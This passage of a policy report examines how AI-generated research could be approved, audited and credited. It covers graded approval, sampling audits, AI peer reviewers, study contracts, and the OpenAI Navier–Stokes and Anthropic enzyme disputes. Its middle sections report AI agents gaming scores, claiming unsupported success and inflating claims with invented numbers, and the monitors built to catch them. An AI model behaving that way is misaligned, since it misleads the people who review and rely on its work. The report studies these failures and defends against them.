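The cipher also shows why the scheme doesn't use averages. It has a lower average score than the conjecture and the enzyme, so averaging would rank it as the least serious of the three. If the company rounded the averages to the nearest level, it would send each paper to two specialists.

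### What an approval record should contain

An approval record shows who allowed a result's release and on what grounds, which a provenance record does not. BLAZE records the decision maker, date, reasons, scope, version and file hash, which is a good basis for an approval record. Jha and colleagues also keep an entry for each claim, with its exact wording, the location of the evidence, its approval status and any later changes.

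Under graded approval, the record should also include the seven scores and the reasons for them, each reviewer's name, and any conflicts of interest. It should describe what each reviewer checked, how long the check took, and what nobody checked. It should list any objections, the committee's answers to them, and the conditions of release. The entry for the famous conjecture might record that one reviewer read the first four chapters, another tested the central lemma on small cases, and nobody read the appendix.

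The company should complete this record before release, because people who write down their reasons afterwards tend to remember them as better than they were. It could publish a short version with the paper that states the approval level and lists the parts that remain unchecked. Security details and the names of reviewers who wish to stay anonymous could be kept in the internal version.

### Batches, linked results and later changes

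A company that releases hundreds of results together should score each one and then the release as a whole. An announcement that a model has solved hundreds of open problems is far more prominent than any single result. The company should therefore require the committee's approval for the announcement, even if accountable owners can approve most of the papers alone. The committee could examine a sample of the papers instead of reading them all.

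When results depend on each other, one faulty step can invalidate several papers, as it did in OpenAI's October release. A lemma should therefore require the same level of approval as the highest-stakes result that relies on it. If a proof of a famous conjecture later uses a lemma that only its owner approved, reviewers should check the lemma at the higher level.

Approval should apply to one version only, particularly if an AI system edits the text afterwards. In another preliminary test, Jha and colleagues gave their two models carefully worded paragraphs that stood for approved text, and asked them to make the text more compelling for a leading journal. All 45 revisions added an unsupported number or a superlative, or removed a cautious phrase. When the models were told to stay within the evidence, 28 of 45 revisions still made at least one of these changes. The paragraphs and data were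 invented for the test, and the count includes some small changes of wording, but somebody should still compare the versions after any such edit. Spelling corrections can go through without new approval, but changes to the claims, evidence, authors or headline should go back to the people who approved the original.

Withdrawing a result should require approval from fewer people than publishing one. If the accountable owner finds a serious fault, they should be able to withdraw the paper immediately, without anyone else's approval, with a notice that explains the fault. The owner should then warn anyone whose work relies on the paper. The committee can review the decision afterwards, partly to check that a correct result wasn't withdrawn because it was embarrassing.

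### Approval by habit

Graded approval does little good if the approvers stop reading carefully. About 156 of the main results in OpenAI's October release came with Lean proofs. If one owner had to approve all of them in a 40-hour week, the owner would have about 15 minutes for each. By the hundredth, the owner might check little more than that the form was complete.

There is little evidence on how well people review AI-generated research under this kind of pressure. Jha and colleagues did not measure how much work their gates create for a manuscript's owner. Yao and colleagues have designed a trial in which 50 students would review manuscripts, half of them with AI feedback. The trial would measure whether the feedback helps students find major problems or leads them to drop correct criticisms. When the plan appeared, the trial did not have ethics approval and recruitment had not begun.

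The evidence from medicine is better, and it is worrying. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less often, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to 46%.

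People also tend to miss problems that seldom occur. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target object in images. The participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a proof is very different from searching an image, so these percentages may not apply. But someone who approves mostly correct lemmas that an AI reviewer has already praised is working under both conditions.

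The order in which reviewers see the material may therefore matter. Traxia's human arbiter would see the AI reviews before making a decision. In the trial that Yao and colleagues plan, participants would finish and lock their own review before seeing any AI feedback. Companies could easily adopt the trial's order. They could also occasionally slip papers with known errors into the queue and record how many the reviewers catch.

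A second reviewer helps only if they work independently of the first. If two independent reviewers each miss 30% of errors, 9% of errors would get past both. If both rely on the same AI-generated summary, they may miss the same errors, in which case the second review adds almost nothing.

Graded approval can reduce the problem by keeping the committee's workload small. It helps less with owners who approve routine results on their own, who are the most likely to approve by habit. Mistakes at that level should do less damage if the company scored the results correctly.

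### Splitting, shared responsibility and delay

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay below it. A team could split the proof of a famous conjecture into twenty lemmas, release each with only an owner's approval, and then post a two-page paper that combines them. The company should score results from the same project together if they support a common claim. For dangerous findings, reviewers should ask what a reader could do with all the published pieces together, even if each seems harmless.

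Staff can also get around the prominence score by publishing quietly and then advertising the result themselves. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager's post on X spread the false claim about ten Erdős problems. A company should count posts by its staff as part of the announcement and require the same approval for them.

Committees can make responsibility less clear. Paper Pilot has a single owner, so everyone knows who is responsible, but nobody else has to examine the work. A committee has more expertise, but each member may assume that somebody else has checked the hardest part. The approval record can reduce this risk if it lists one person for each check and any part without a name counts as unchecked.

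Letting the most serious score decide could also send too many results to the committee. If each of the seven factors had an independent one-in-ten chance of scoring 3, about 52% of results would need committee approval. The true share would probably be lower, since serious scores tend to occur together, but a company should track it. If the committee has to consider half of all results, the definitions in the table are too strict.

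The scheme may not save as much work as supporters hope. OpenAI's October release contained 372 families of results. Suppose owners spend two hours on each of the 156 families whose main results are formalized, a committee spends 100 hours on each of the ten most prominent unformalized ones, and pairs of specialists spend a combined 25 hours on each of the remaining 206. The total is about 6,460 hours, only 13% less than the 7,440 needed for one expert to spend 20 hours on every family. The main benefit is that the formalized results could appear within days, while the ten most prominent unformalized ones would get five times as much attention as under a uniform rule.

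A committee can also cause delay by failing to answer. A good rule would pass the request to a named deputy after 14 days and require written reasons for any further delay. Releasing a result because nobody objected would defeat the purpose of the controls. Archiving it, as Traxia would do with an unanswered research proposal, would be wasteful when the proof is finished and other people are working on the same problem.

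### Approval levels in the laboratory

Most mathematical results differ mainly in prominence and in how hard they are to check. The stakes vary much more in experimental science, where one laboratory might publish both a routine measurement of a solvent and a claim about a safe drug dose. Graded approval is therefore more useful there, but it will speed up publication for fewer results, because few laboratory findings would score 1 on ease of checking.

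Approval at publication also comes too late if the experiment itself is dangerous. Yao and colleagues propose moving from digital to physical research in stages. BLAZE, which currently handles only digital work, would first check laboratory protocols without operating equipment. It could then operate approved equipment if a person authorized each run. At the last stage, it could adjust low-risk experiments by itself within preset limits.

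In the planned stages beyond digital work, good results with one instrument or one kind of hazard would not give the system permission to work with another. A company could adopt this rule now, and its approval levels should follow it. A team with a long record of reliable simulations would then not get an easier route to publication for its first animal study.

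## The case for auditing the research process instead of every result

Even with graded approval, people would need an estimated 6,460 hours to check a release like OpenAI's in October. Supporters of the fifth position think human reviewers cannot keep up for long, however a company organizes them. They want companies to use a process audit, which means checking a random sample of results thoroughly, publishing the error rate, and releasing the rest if that rate is low enough.

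Gusev and Bernal Neira set out this argument in September 2026. They describe three sources of trust in a result: mechanical checks such as Lean or a rerun of a computation, review by AI agents, and review by people. They propose that each field decide which of these to require for each kind of result. Experts would check a random sample of the claims that agents had accepted, and repeat the audit whenever the models changed. If the agents judged no worse than people, the field could accept that kind of result without a human reader. If a later audit found that the agents judged worse than people, the field would require human readers again. Factories have long inspected random samples when they make too many goods to test each one.

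Human review sets a lower standard than many people assume. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the flaws researchers planted in manuscripts. Large replication projects reproduced only 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics.

But a process that only matches the human error rate could still do more damage than human researchers do, because it produces so many more papers. If a company's agents wrote 1,000 economics papers a year and 39% failed to replicate, the company would add 390 doubtful papers to the literature. Researchers could reasonably demand a lower error rate from such a prolific source.

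An audit also has to cover the tools that do the checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents built software to prove lower bounds for optimization problems, with certificates that a separate program could check. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit by agents found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps, and only 188 of the bounds passed a recheck. Nobody showed that any of the bounds was false. Running a sample of the certificates through the original checker would not have revealed the invalid steps.

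### What 60 clean manuscripts would show

Suppose experts check 60 manuscripts drawn at random from the 722 in OpenAI's October release and find no errors. If a share p of all the manuscripts were flawed, the chance of drawing 60 sound ones would be about (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. OpenAI could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 35 of the 722 manuscripts (4.9%) are flawed. So even an audit that found no errors would be compatible with many more faulty papers than the three OpenAI withdrew.

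At the 20 hours per manuscript assumed earlier, the audit would take 1,200 hours instead of 14,440. Lowering the bound to 1% would require about 300 clean manuscripts in a row, or somewhat fewer in a collection this small.

The calculation assumes that the experts notice every flaw. If they notice only half of the flawed manuscripts, the bound doubles, because they are then much more likely to find no flaws in the sample by chance.

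| Result of the audit | Flawed manuscripts that experts notice | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Flawed manuscripts among 722 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in 60 | All | 4.9% | 35 |
| No errors in 60 | 70% | 7.0% | 50 |
| No errors in 60 | 30% | 16.2% | 117 |
| One error in 60 | All | 7.7% | 55 |

The 30% row is close to what trials of peer review found, but an auditor with 20 hours for one paper should do better than a typical referee. A company could estimate its auditors' detection rate by planting known errors, though the estimate may be too high because planted errors can be easier to spot than the ones agents make.

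An expert who reads one paper from a family of linked papers may take a lemma from another as given, and so miss an inherited error like the one behind the October withdrawals. Linked papers also provide less evidence about the process than the same number of independent papers. If the 60 manuscripts came from 30 families, and the papers in each family were either all sound or all flawed, the company would have made only 30 independent tests, and the bound on its process would be 9.5%.

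Sampling whole families is therefore better. If sixty sampled families were all clean, the bound would again be 4.9%, or about 18 of the 372 families, but the experts would have to read about 116 manuscripts. They should also check any lemma that several families rely on, even if none of those families is in the sample.

The company shouldn't choose the sample itself. It could publish digital fingerprints of all the files and then let an outside institution draw the sample, so that nobody could correct the chosen papers before the audit.

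### What a finished paper leaves out

Reading the finished paper may be enough to audit a proof, but the work behind an experimental paper can have several kinds of fault that the paper doesn't show.

An agent may discard failed runs. Suppose it planned 24 training runs, four crashed, and it reports the average of the other 20. The average is accurate, but readers can't tell from it that the method failed in one run out of six. An agent may also change its hypothesis. If it tests whether a drug improves memory, finds nothing, and then notices that the patients slept better, it can write the paper as though sleep had been the original question. The usual statistical threshold gives much less protection against false positives when the researcher picks the hypothesis after seeing the data.

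Using test data for tuning causes a similar problem. If 100 programs answer 100 yes-or-no questions by guessing, they will average about 50 right, but the best will typically get 62 or 63. If an agent tries all 100 on the test data and reports only the best one, readers will think it has found a program that works. None of this requires intent to deceive, and agents make it more likely because they can try so many variations with little effort.

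### Fixing the plan and the evidence beforehand

In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) propose that a person approve a study contract before an agent starts work. The contract specifies the question, the broadest claim the study may make, the data, the conditions to compare, the measurements and the rules for interpreting them. It also lists the expected runs and the evidence each claim will need. Medical researchers do something similar when they register clinical trials in advance.

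If the contract lists 24 runs, the final record must account for all 24, including any that crash. A retry counts as another attempt at the same run. Digital fingerprints link the approved plan to the code the agent runs, so an auditor can detect later changes to either. The agent can propose changes to the contract but cannot approve them.

Research often has to change direction, so the contract also specifies which changes the agent may make by itself. It might allow the agent to stop unpromising runs early under a stated rule. For any other change, the company would have to approve an amendment or label the work exploratory.

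Without the contract, even the most capable reviewer cannot detect some faults. Suppose the files from two studies are identical and show no test at a second hospital, but only the first study's contract required one. Only the first study breached its contract, but a reviewer who sees only the files cannot tell which study that is.

Waks and Glocker tested this on eight pairs of study packages, each with one sound version and one containing a planted fault. A simple program that had the contracts caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Eighteen AI judges without the contracts flagged a defect in 104 of 144 cases and abstained or failed to return a usable answer in the other 40. At least 16 judges caught each of the six faults that left a contradiction in the files, such as unequal budgets for two methods. Only two caught a missing description of how the data had been split, and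 only one caught a missing file of measurements.

The comparison favored the program, which had the right rule to apply in each case, and Waks and Glocker wrote all the test packages themselves. They say the test does not show that the program is a better reviewer. A study that keeps to its contract can also be wrong, since an agent can carry out a bad plan exactly as written. An agent rewarded for compliance might also propose trivial studies that are easy to complete as promised.

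*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a simpler system that uses two gates to check whether the evidence for a claim exists. Before a task starts, the approval gate checks that the agent has named the files, measurements and run record that would prove success. Afterwards, the verification gate confirms that the run finished and the files exist.

Chen tested the system on eight short machine-learning tasks, using one model and running each task once. With instructions alone, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks but had evidence for none. With only the verification gate, two claims lacked the required evidence. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth. Chen reports these results as false-claim rates of 100%, 25% and 0%.

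The 25% figure makes the verification gate look worse than it was. Chen reports that it blocked both of the unsupported claims, so the approval gate's main benefit was to avoid wasted runs. The approval gate also stopped a task that the system had completed successfully with only the verification gate. The larger limitation is that neither gate evaluates the science, so a complete file of measurements from a badly designed experiment would pass.

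### One model, two kinds of research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* shows how an agent can carry out every step of a project and still produce a bad paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and allowed it six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

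The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticized the choice of data and experiments and found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

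The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also too few to estimate a failure rate. But the agents asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times, and the agents' own review step never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the authors later found, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A company could have stopped both papers by requiring a favorable review before release.

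Agents running the same model did much better at a more measurable task. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project at Anthropic in which agents looked for ways to train ten faults, including deception and flattery, out of language models. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

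Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents, unlike the human researchers, could revise their ideas after seeing how those ideas performed. Each of the agents' winning scores was also the best of roughly 150, which makes it look better than it is.

The project illustrates process controls well. Before each experiment, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and nobody could change the paper after seeing the results. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another compared the code with the paper. A separate program scored the trained models, and the agents could not access the data for a final test.

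Another monitor later searched the agents' records for cheating, and Chen and colleagues confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method. The true rate could be higher because this counts only the cheating the monitor caught. Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, also reviewed the suspected cases, so it may have overlooked tricks it would use itself.

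The two projects show why a company can't measure one error rate for a model and apply it everywhere. Anthropic's agents could check their methods against benchmarks, while the agents in the NeurIPS test had to judge for themselves what counted as a good answer. The software around the model matters too. Gusev and Bernal Neira point to ScientistTwo, a research system that also uses Opus 4.8 for its experiments. Human reviewers rated its papers about as highly as accepted conference papers, though its builders ran that evaluation.

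### Automated reviewers against human ones

A process audit saves the most time if AI reviewers can do the routine checking, and recent tests suggest the best ones are useful. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues no human reviewer had mentioned.

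The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans. They often misunderstood a subfield's methods, lost track of material in long papers, or exaggerated minor problems. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist human reviewers rather than replace them.

Tests with planted errors give auditors a more direct measure of how well AI reviewers find mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This fits Waks and Glocker's finding that AI judges rarely notice missing evidence. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the test does not show how much time people would spend dismissing bad criticisms.

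AI reviewers vary widely in how many errors they catch. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems found about 71% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers, while two freely available models built for reviewing found less than 3% in either field. A company that reports only that an AI system reviewed its papers therefore tells readers very little about how thorough the review was.

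People who receive AI reviews seem to like them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, which collected 5,834 survey responses. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the survey measured opinions of the reviews, and an author may be impressed by a review that missed the paper's worst mistake.

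Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it might seem because their judgments overlap. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test in which nine AI judges had so many errors in common that they were equivalent to about two independent judges. If each judge misses 30% of errors, nine independent judges would together miss about 2 errors in 100,000, while two would miss 9,000 in 100,000.

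### What an average error rate can hide

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of Britain's AI Security Institute, argue that agents' errors are likely to be ones reviewers miss. They write about AI safety research, but much of their reasoning applies to other fields where work is hard to judge. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents may also make mistakes no human researcher would, which reviewers don't know to look for. Because copies of a model share the same training, one misconception can appear in hundreds of papers.

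If Bowkis and colleagues are right, experts who caught most of the planted errors in an audit could still miss most of the real ones, and the published error rate would be too low. The danger is greater when someone has to judge what an experiment means than in mathematics, where a proof checker checks the logic of an argument regardless of how convincing it sounds.

The error rate will also change with each new model. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that Opus 4.8 scored 10% on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of tasks from real research, while the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 65%, according to its developer. A better model probably makes fewer errors, but it may make different ones, and people may give it harder problems. The 1,200-hour audit would take one expert about eight months, and by then the company might be using another model. Twenty experts could finish in a week and a half, but the company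 would have to pay them again after every important change. The company should publish the error rate with the model, software and subject it applies to.

Even an accurate average doesn't show which papers are wrong. A random sample of 60 papers from 722 has only about an 8% chance of including any particular one. If only one paper contains a mistake, and that mistake is disastrous, the audit will probably miss it and the process will have an excellent record. That risk may be acceptable for routine lemmas, but not for drug doses. Process audits therefore work best at the lowest approval level, with individual review for any result that could do serious harm.

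In laboratory science, auditing a result properly often means repeating the experiment. Sixty repeats of a six-month mouse study would cost far more than reading 60 proofs, so most companies would have to accept a smaller sample and a much weaker bound on the failure rate. Ten successful repeats would still be compatible with a rate as high as 26%.

Inspecting research while it is under way is more practical than checking every result. Many countries already require this for safety tests of drugs and chemicals, under rules known as good laboratory practice. A study director approves a written plan before the experiment begins, and a separate quality assurance unit inspects the work and the records. A company could inspect its agents' work in a similar way, by keeping instrument logs that the agents cannot edit and by checking samples without notice.

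## Prior work, credit and customers' data

An audit can show that agents followed an approved plan and reached a correct result, but not that the company had a right to the ideas and data the agents used. Journals sometimes retract papers whose findings nobody disputes. COPE, which advises journals on ethics, accepts plagiarism, unauthorized use of data and unethical research as grounds for retraction.

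Such reasons seldom justify suppressing a correct theorem. If a company took an unpublished idea from a mathematician, hiding the proof would deprive readers of it and give her nothing. Delaying the announcement until she had published, and then crediting her, would help her more. Laboratory data need stricter treatment, because the people who collected them may have promised patients or partners to use them for only one purpose. A company that holds such data without permission should publish nothing based on them until it gets permission.

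In September 2026, outside researchers raised questions of this kind about OpenAI, over the Navier–Stokes equations, and then about Anthropic, over an enzyme.

### What each side proved

The mathematicians in the first dispute were Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic employee who announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later. They and OpenAI worked on versions of the same equations:

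∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f an external force, such as stirring. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers the $1 million prize for a proof of any one of four statements. Statement A is that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth in unlimited space, and B is the same claim for space that repeats periodically. Statement C is that some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown in unlimited space, and D is the same claim for periodic space.

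Allowing a force makes a breakdown easier to construct. A mathematician can write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite, then choose the force f that balances the equation. Usually f becomes infinite too, which the rules forbid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the hard part is making the large terms cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

| Equations | Outside force | Who announced a breakdown |
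|---|---|---|
| Euler | Smooth | Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| Euler | None | OpenAI |
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI (statements C and D) |
| Navier–Stokes | None | Neither side |

OpenAI's Euler result is the stronger of the two, because zero force also counts as smooth. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved similar breakdowns for two related systems, one describing water seeping through sand. They formalized their results in Lean and credited the method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years developing it.

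A third group, at the California Institute of Technology, announced a result on the unforced Euler equations within hours of the pair. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, judged that this result still lacked a rigorous proof of stability, according to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, a collection of posts from those days. Several groups were evidently close to results of this kind, so similar timing is weak evidence of copying.

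### From August to the two announcements

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for about a year with AI models from several companies, including OpenAI's Codex, which Buckmaster paid for from his research funds. According to the Hindustan Times article *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, they obtained their Euler result on 15 August and verified it by machine on 22 August. Their Codex sessions contained every draft.

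OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August. By its own account, its researchers heard on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. They gave statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups of agents and C and D to others. About 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group of about 10,000 agents finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Formalization and checking took another 17 hours.

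The rumor that prompted this is hard to trace. *A Modest Proposal*, a post on the Columbia mathematics blog, dates its first public appearance to 4 September, three days after OpenAI says it began. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research organization Epoch AI, had heard versions privately before then. He wrote that none of the people spreading the rumor at OpenAI could trace it to anyone outside the company. OpenAI's researchers could therefore have heard it by 1 September, but Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later described it as a rumor on the internet.

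On 3 September Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI to correct the rumor. If OpenAI's dates are right, the agents were already running, so his email can't have started the effort. The mathematician asked for details so that they could avoid competing, and offered him computing time. Buckmaster asked to speak the following week. On 4 September OpenAI asked to meet that day, but he still asked to wait until the following week. On 6 September, after its proof had passed the Lean check, OpenAI again pressed him to talk that day.

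Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, took part in the two calls that followed, but Alpöge was not on either. No one has independently checked the two men's accounts of what they said.

Buckmaster says he first heard that the model had received only the problem statement. During the call, he says, he learned that a whole team had been involved, had tried several approaches and had used a vast amount of computing power. He describes two offers. In one, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its proof the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting OpenAI's proof and acknowledging the model. He says Bubeck twice wanted Alpöge removed as an author. When he said he would go public, he says, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

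Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, he says he offered to let Buckmaster lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof. He thought it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work, and said it would be simpler if Alpöge were not one. Bubeck apologized for the career remark. He says he made it after Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he withdrew it immediately.

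The accounts of the authorship dispute conflict less than the headlines suggested. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* reports that Bubeck wanted Alpöge off the Euler paper. But Hindustan Times describes this demand together with the offer to write up OpenAI's proof, and if Bubeck meant only that write-up, both men could be telling the truth. Their accounts of tone and intent are harder to reconcile, and a written offer would have left less room for misunderstanding.

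Buckmaster and Alpöge published first and apologized that they had not had time to make their papers readable. OpenAI made its announcement on 8 September, 12 hours later according to Quanta Magazine. In it, the company recognized the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

### Whether the model learned from the drafts

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

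*How your data is used to improve model performance* says OpenAI may train on content from individual ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, and that opting out applies only to new conversations. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, points out that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' content by default. The type of account the pair used is not publicly known.

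Buckmaster had two main reasons for suspicion. First, the training run began after the pair had found their result, so OpenAI had an opportunity to train on their drafts. But a run that starts on 28 August doesn't necessarily include data from that month. Second, he considered the use of a force too specialized an approach for a model to reach from the problem statement in a few days. But statements C and D explicitly mention a force, and the agents could search a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's paper also discusses published work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, according to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026). The model could have found the approach there.

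OpenAI's main mathematical argument is that the proofs differ significantly. But according to eChai Ventures' summary of a press briefing, Bubeck said the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Alpöge started reading the proof and thought it looked closer to another Euler proof he and Buckmaster had than to the one they had published. If the Codex sessions also contained that other proof, comparing OpenAI's paper with only the published one could miss the closer resemblance.

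The public evidence does not show that OpenAI used the drafts. On the day of the announcements, Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether it had and that he was accusing nobody. He later became more suspicious, and told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that circumstantial evidence suggested OpenAI had known more than it admitted, though he added that this could mean the agents rather than people. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that he wanted an independent investigation. There seems to have been neither an investigation nor a settlement. The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) reports that mathematicians were still arguing in mid-October about whether the episode was plagiarism.

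### The enzyme dispute

Anthropic faced a similar question when it said on 23 September that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen says that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times covered the group's complaint in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

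Both statements could be true if Claude added something to what the group already knew. In that case, a fair announcement would describe what the group had found, what it had told Claude and what was new. The group's dated laboratory notebooks could show what it had found, and the transcripts of its conversations could show what it had told Claude. A biochemist would have to compare those records with Anthropic's result to establish what was new.

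An idea can be easier to trace in laboratory science than in mathematics. Two mathematicians can find the same lemma independently by thinking about the same problem, but an agent can't work out an unpublished measurement by thinking. If a result depends on a number that only one laboratory had measured, the company must have obtained the number from that laboratory or measured it again. Measuring it again would leave samples and instrument records that an outsider could check.

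### Controls that could have settled the facts

*The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026), a law student's analysis of the Navier–Stokes dispute, argues that researchers have little legal protection for unpublished ideas. Copyright covers the wording of a draft but not the ideas in it, and patents generally exclude mathematical formulas. A court might also decide that a researcher who typed a secret into an AI system had given up the secrecy that trade secret law requires. The AI company writes its own terms of service, which may allow it to use what customers type. Regulators can act against misleading privacy promises, but a promise may be accurate and still give customers very little protection.

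A company's internal controls therefore matter more than the law here. The table applies seven of them to the two disputes.

| Control | What it could have established | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier between customer data and research teams | That staff and agents had no way to open the customers' sessions | Whether the model had already trained on them |
| Access logs that an outsider can inspect | Who or what opened which files, and when | What staff heard in conversation |
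| A record of why the company chose the problem | What the rumor said, and whether it mentioned a method | Whether the writer left something out |
| A literature search | Which ideas were already in print, and whom to cite | Who had the same idea unpublished |
| Rules for contacting competing researchers | What OpenAI offered, to whom and for which paper | Whether the offer was fair |
| A conflict-of-interest check | That Buckmaster was a customer and Alpöge worked for a competitor | Whether either fact influenced a decision |
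| A neutral person to settle credit | A fair order of release and wording of acknowledgments | Disputed facts that nobody recorded |

The usual restrictions stop employees from reading customers' files, but training on those files is the harder problem. De-identification protects customers' privacy but not their ideas, because removing an author's name from a proof leaves the proof intact. A company could keep customers' content out of any model it uses for research, or train on it only after a delay. With a 12-month delay, almost nothing from the pair's year of work could have reached OpenAI's August model. The company would have to do without its customers' most recent year of data, a real but probably bearable loss.

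A researcher's ideas can reach an AI system through someone else's account. Buckmaster suggested to CNBC that panel members who review research proposals may summarize them with language models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*. He described a risk rather than a documented case, but an applicant can't opt out on a reviewer's account. A barrier that excludes customers' content by default would also protect the applicant.

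An auditor could also search the training data for distinctive formulas and phrases from the pair's drafts. Alpöge says they had made puns on the name of one construction, and these might be easy to find. Finding no match would largely clear OpenAI, although the search could miss a paraphrase. A match would show that the model had trained on the drafts, but not that it needed them. To test that, OpenAI would have to train a copy without the drafts and repeat the run, which NPR estimates cost $6–10 million in computing. One failed run still wouldn't settle the question, because it could have failed by chance.

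Access logs help only if they are complete. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live web access. But according to TNW, he said that the company's monitors used to run only on deployed models and not during evaluations. An outside inspector would need to know which systems had logs at the time of the run, and would have to keep those logs confidential because they would contain other customers' data.

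Before starting the first agent, a company should record why it chose the problem. A rumor is a legitimate reason, since researchers have long worked harder when they heard that a rival was close. The record should include the rumor's wording, source and date. In OpenAI's case, it could have explained the gap between 1 September and the rumor's public appearance, and shown whether anyone had mentioned a smooth force.

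The company could also use such a record to decide when to contact a competitor. OpenAI's mathematician asked Buckmaster for details on 3 September, but the company told him about its own proof only on 6 September, when little was left to discuss except timing and credit. If OpenAI had told Buckmaster and Alpöge about its run at the start, they might have corrected its belief that they had solved Navier–Stokes. But a company that asks for a competitor's unpublished details creates the suspicion it wants to avoid. The competitor could instead give a neutral person a description of the theorem and publish a digital fingerprint of the draft. If the pair had published a fingerprint on 22 August, they could later have proved what they had by that date without revealing it to anyone.

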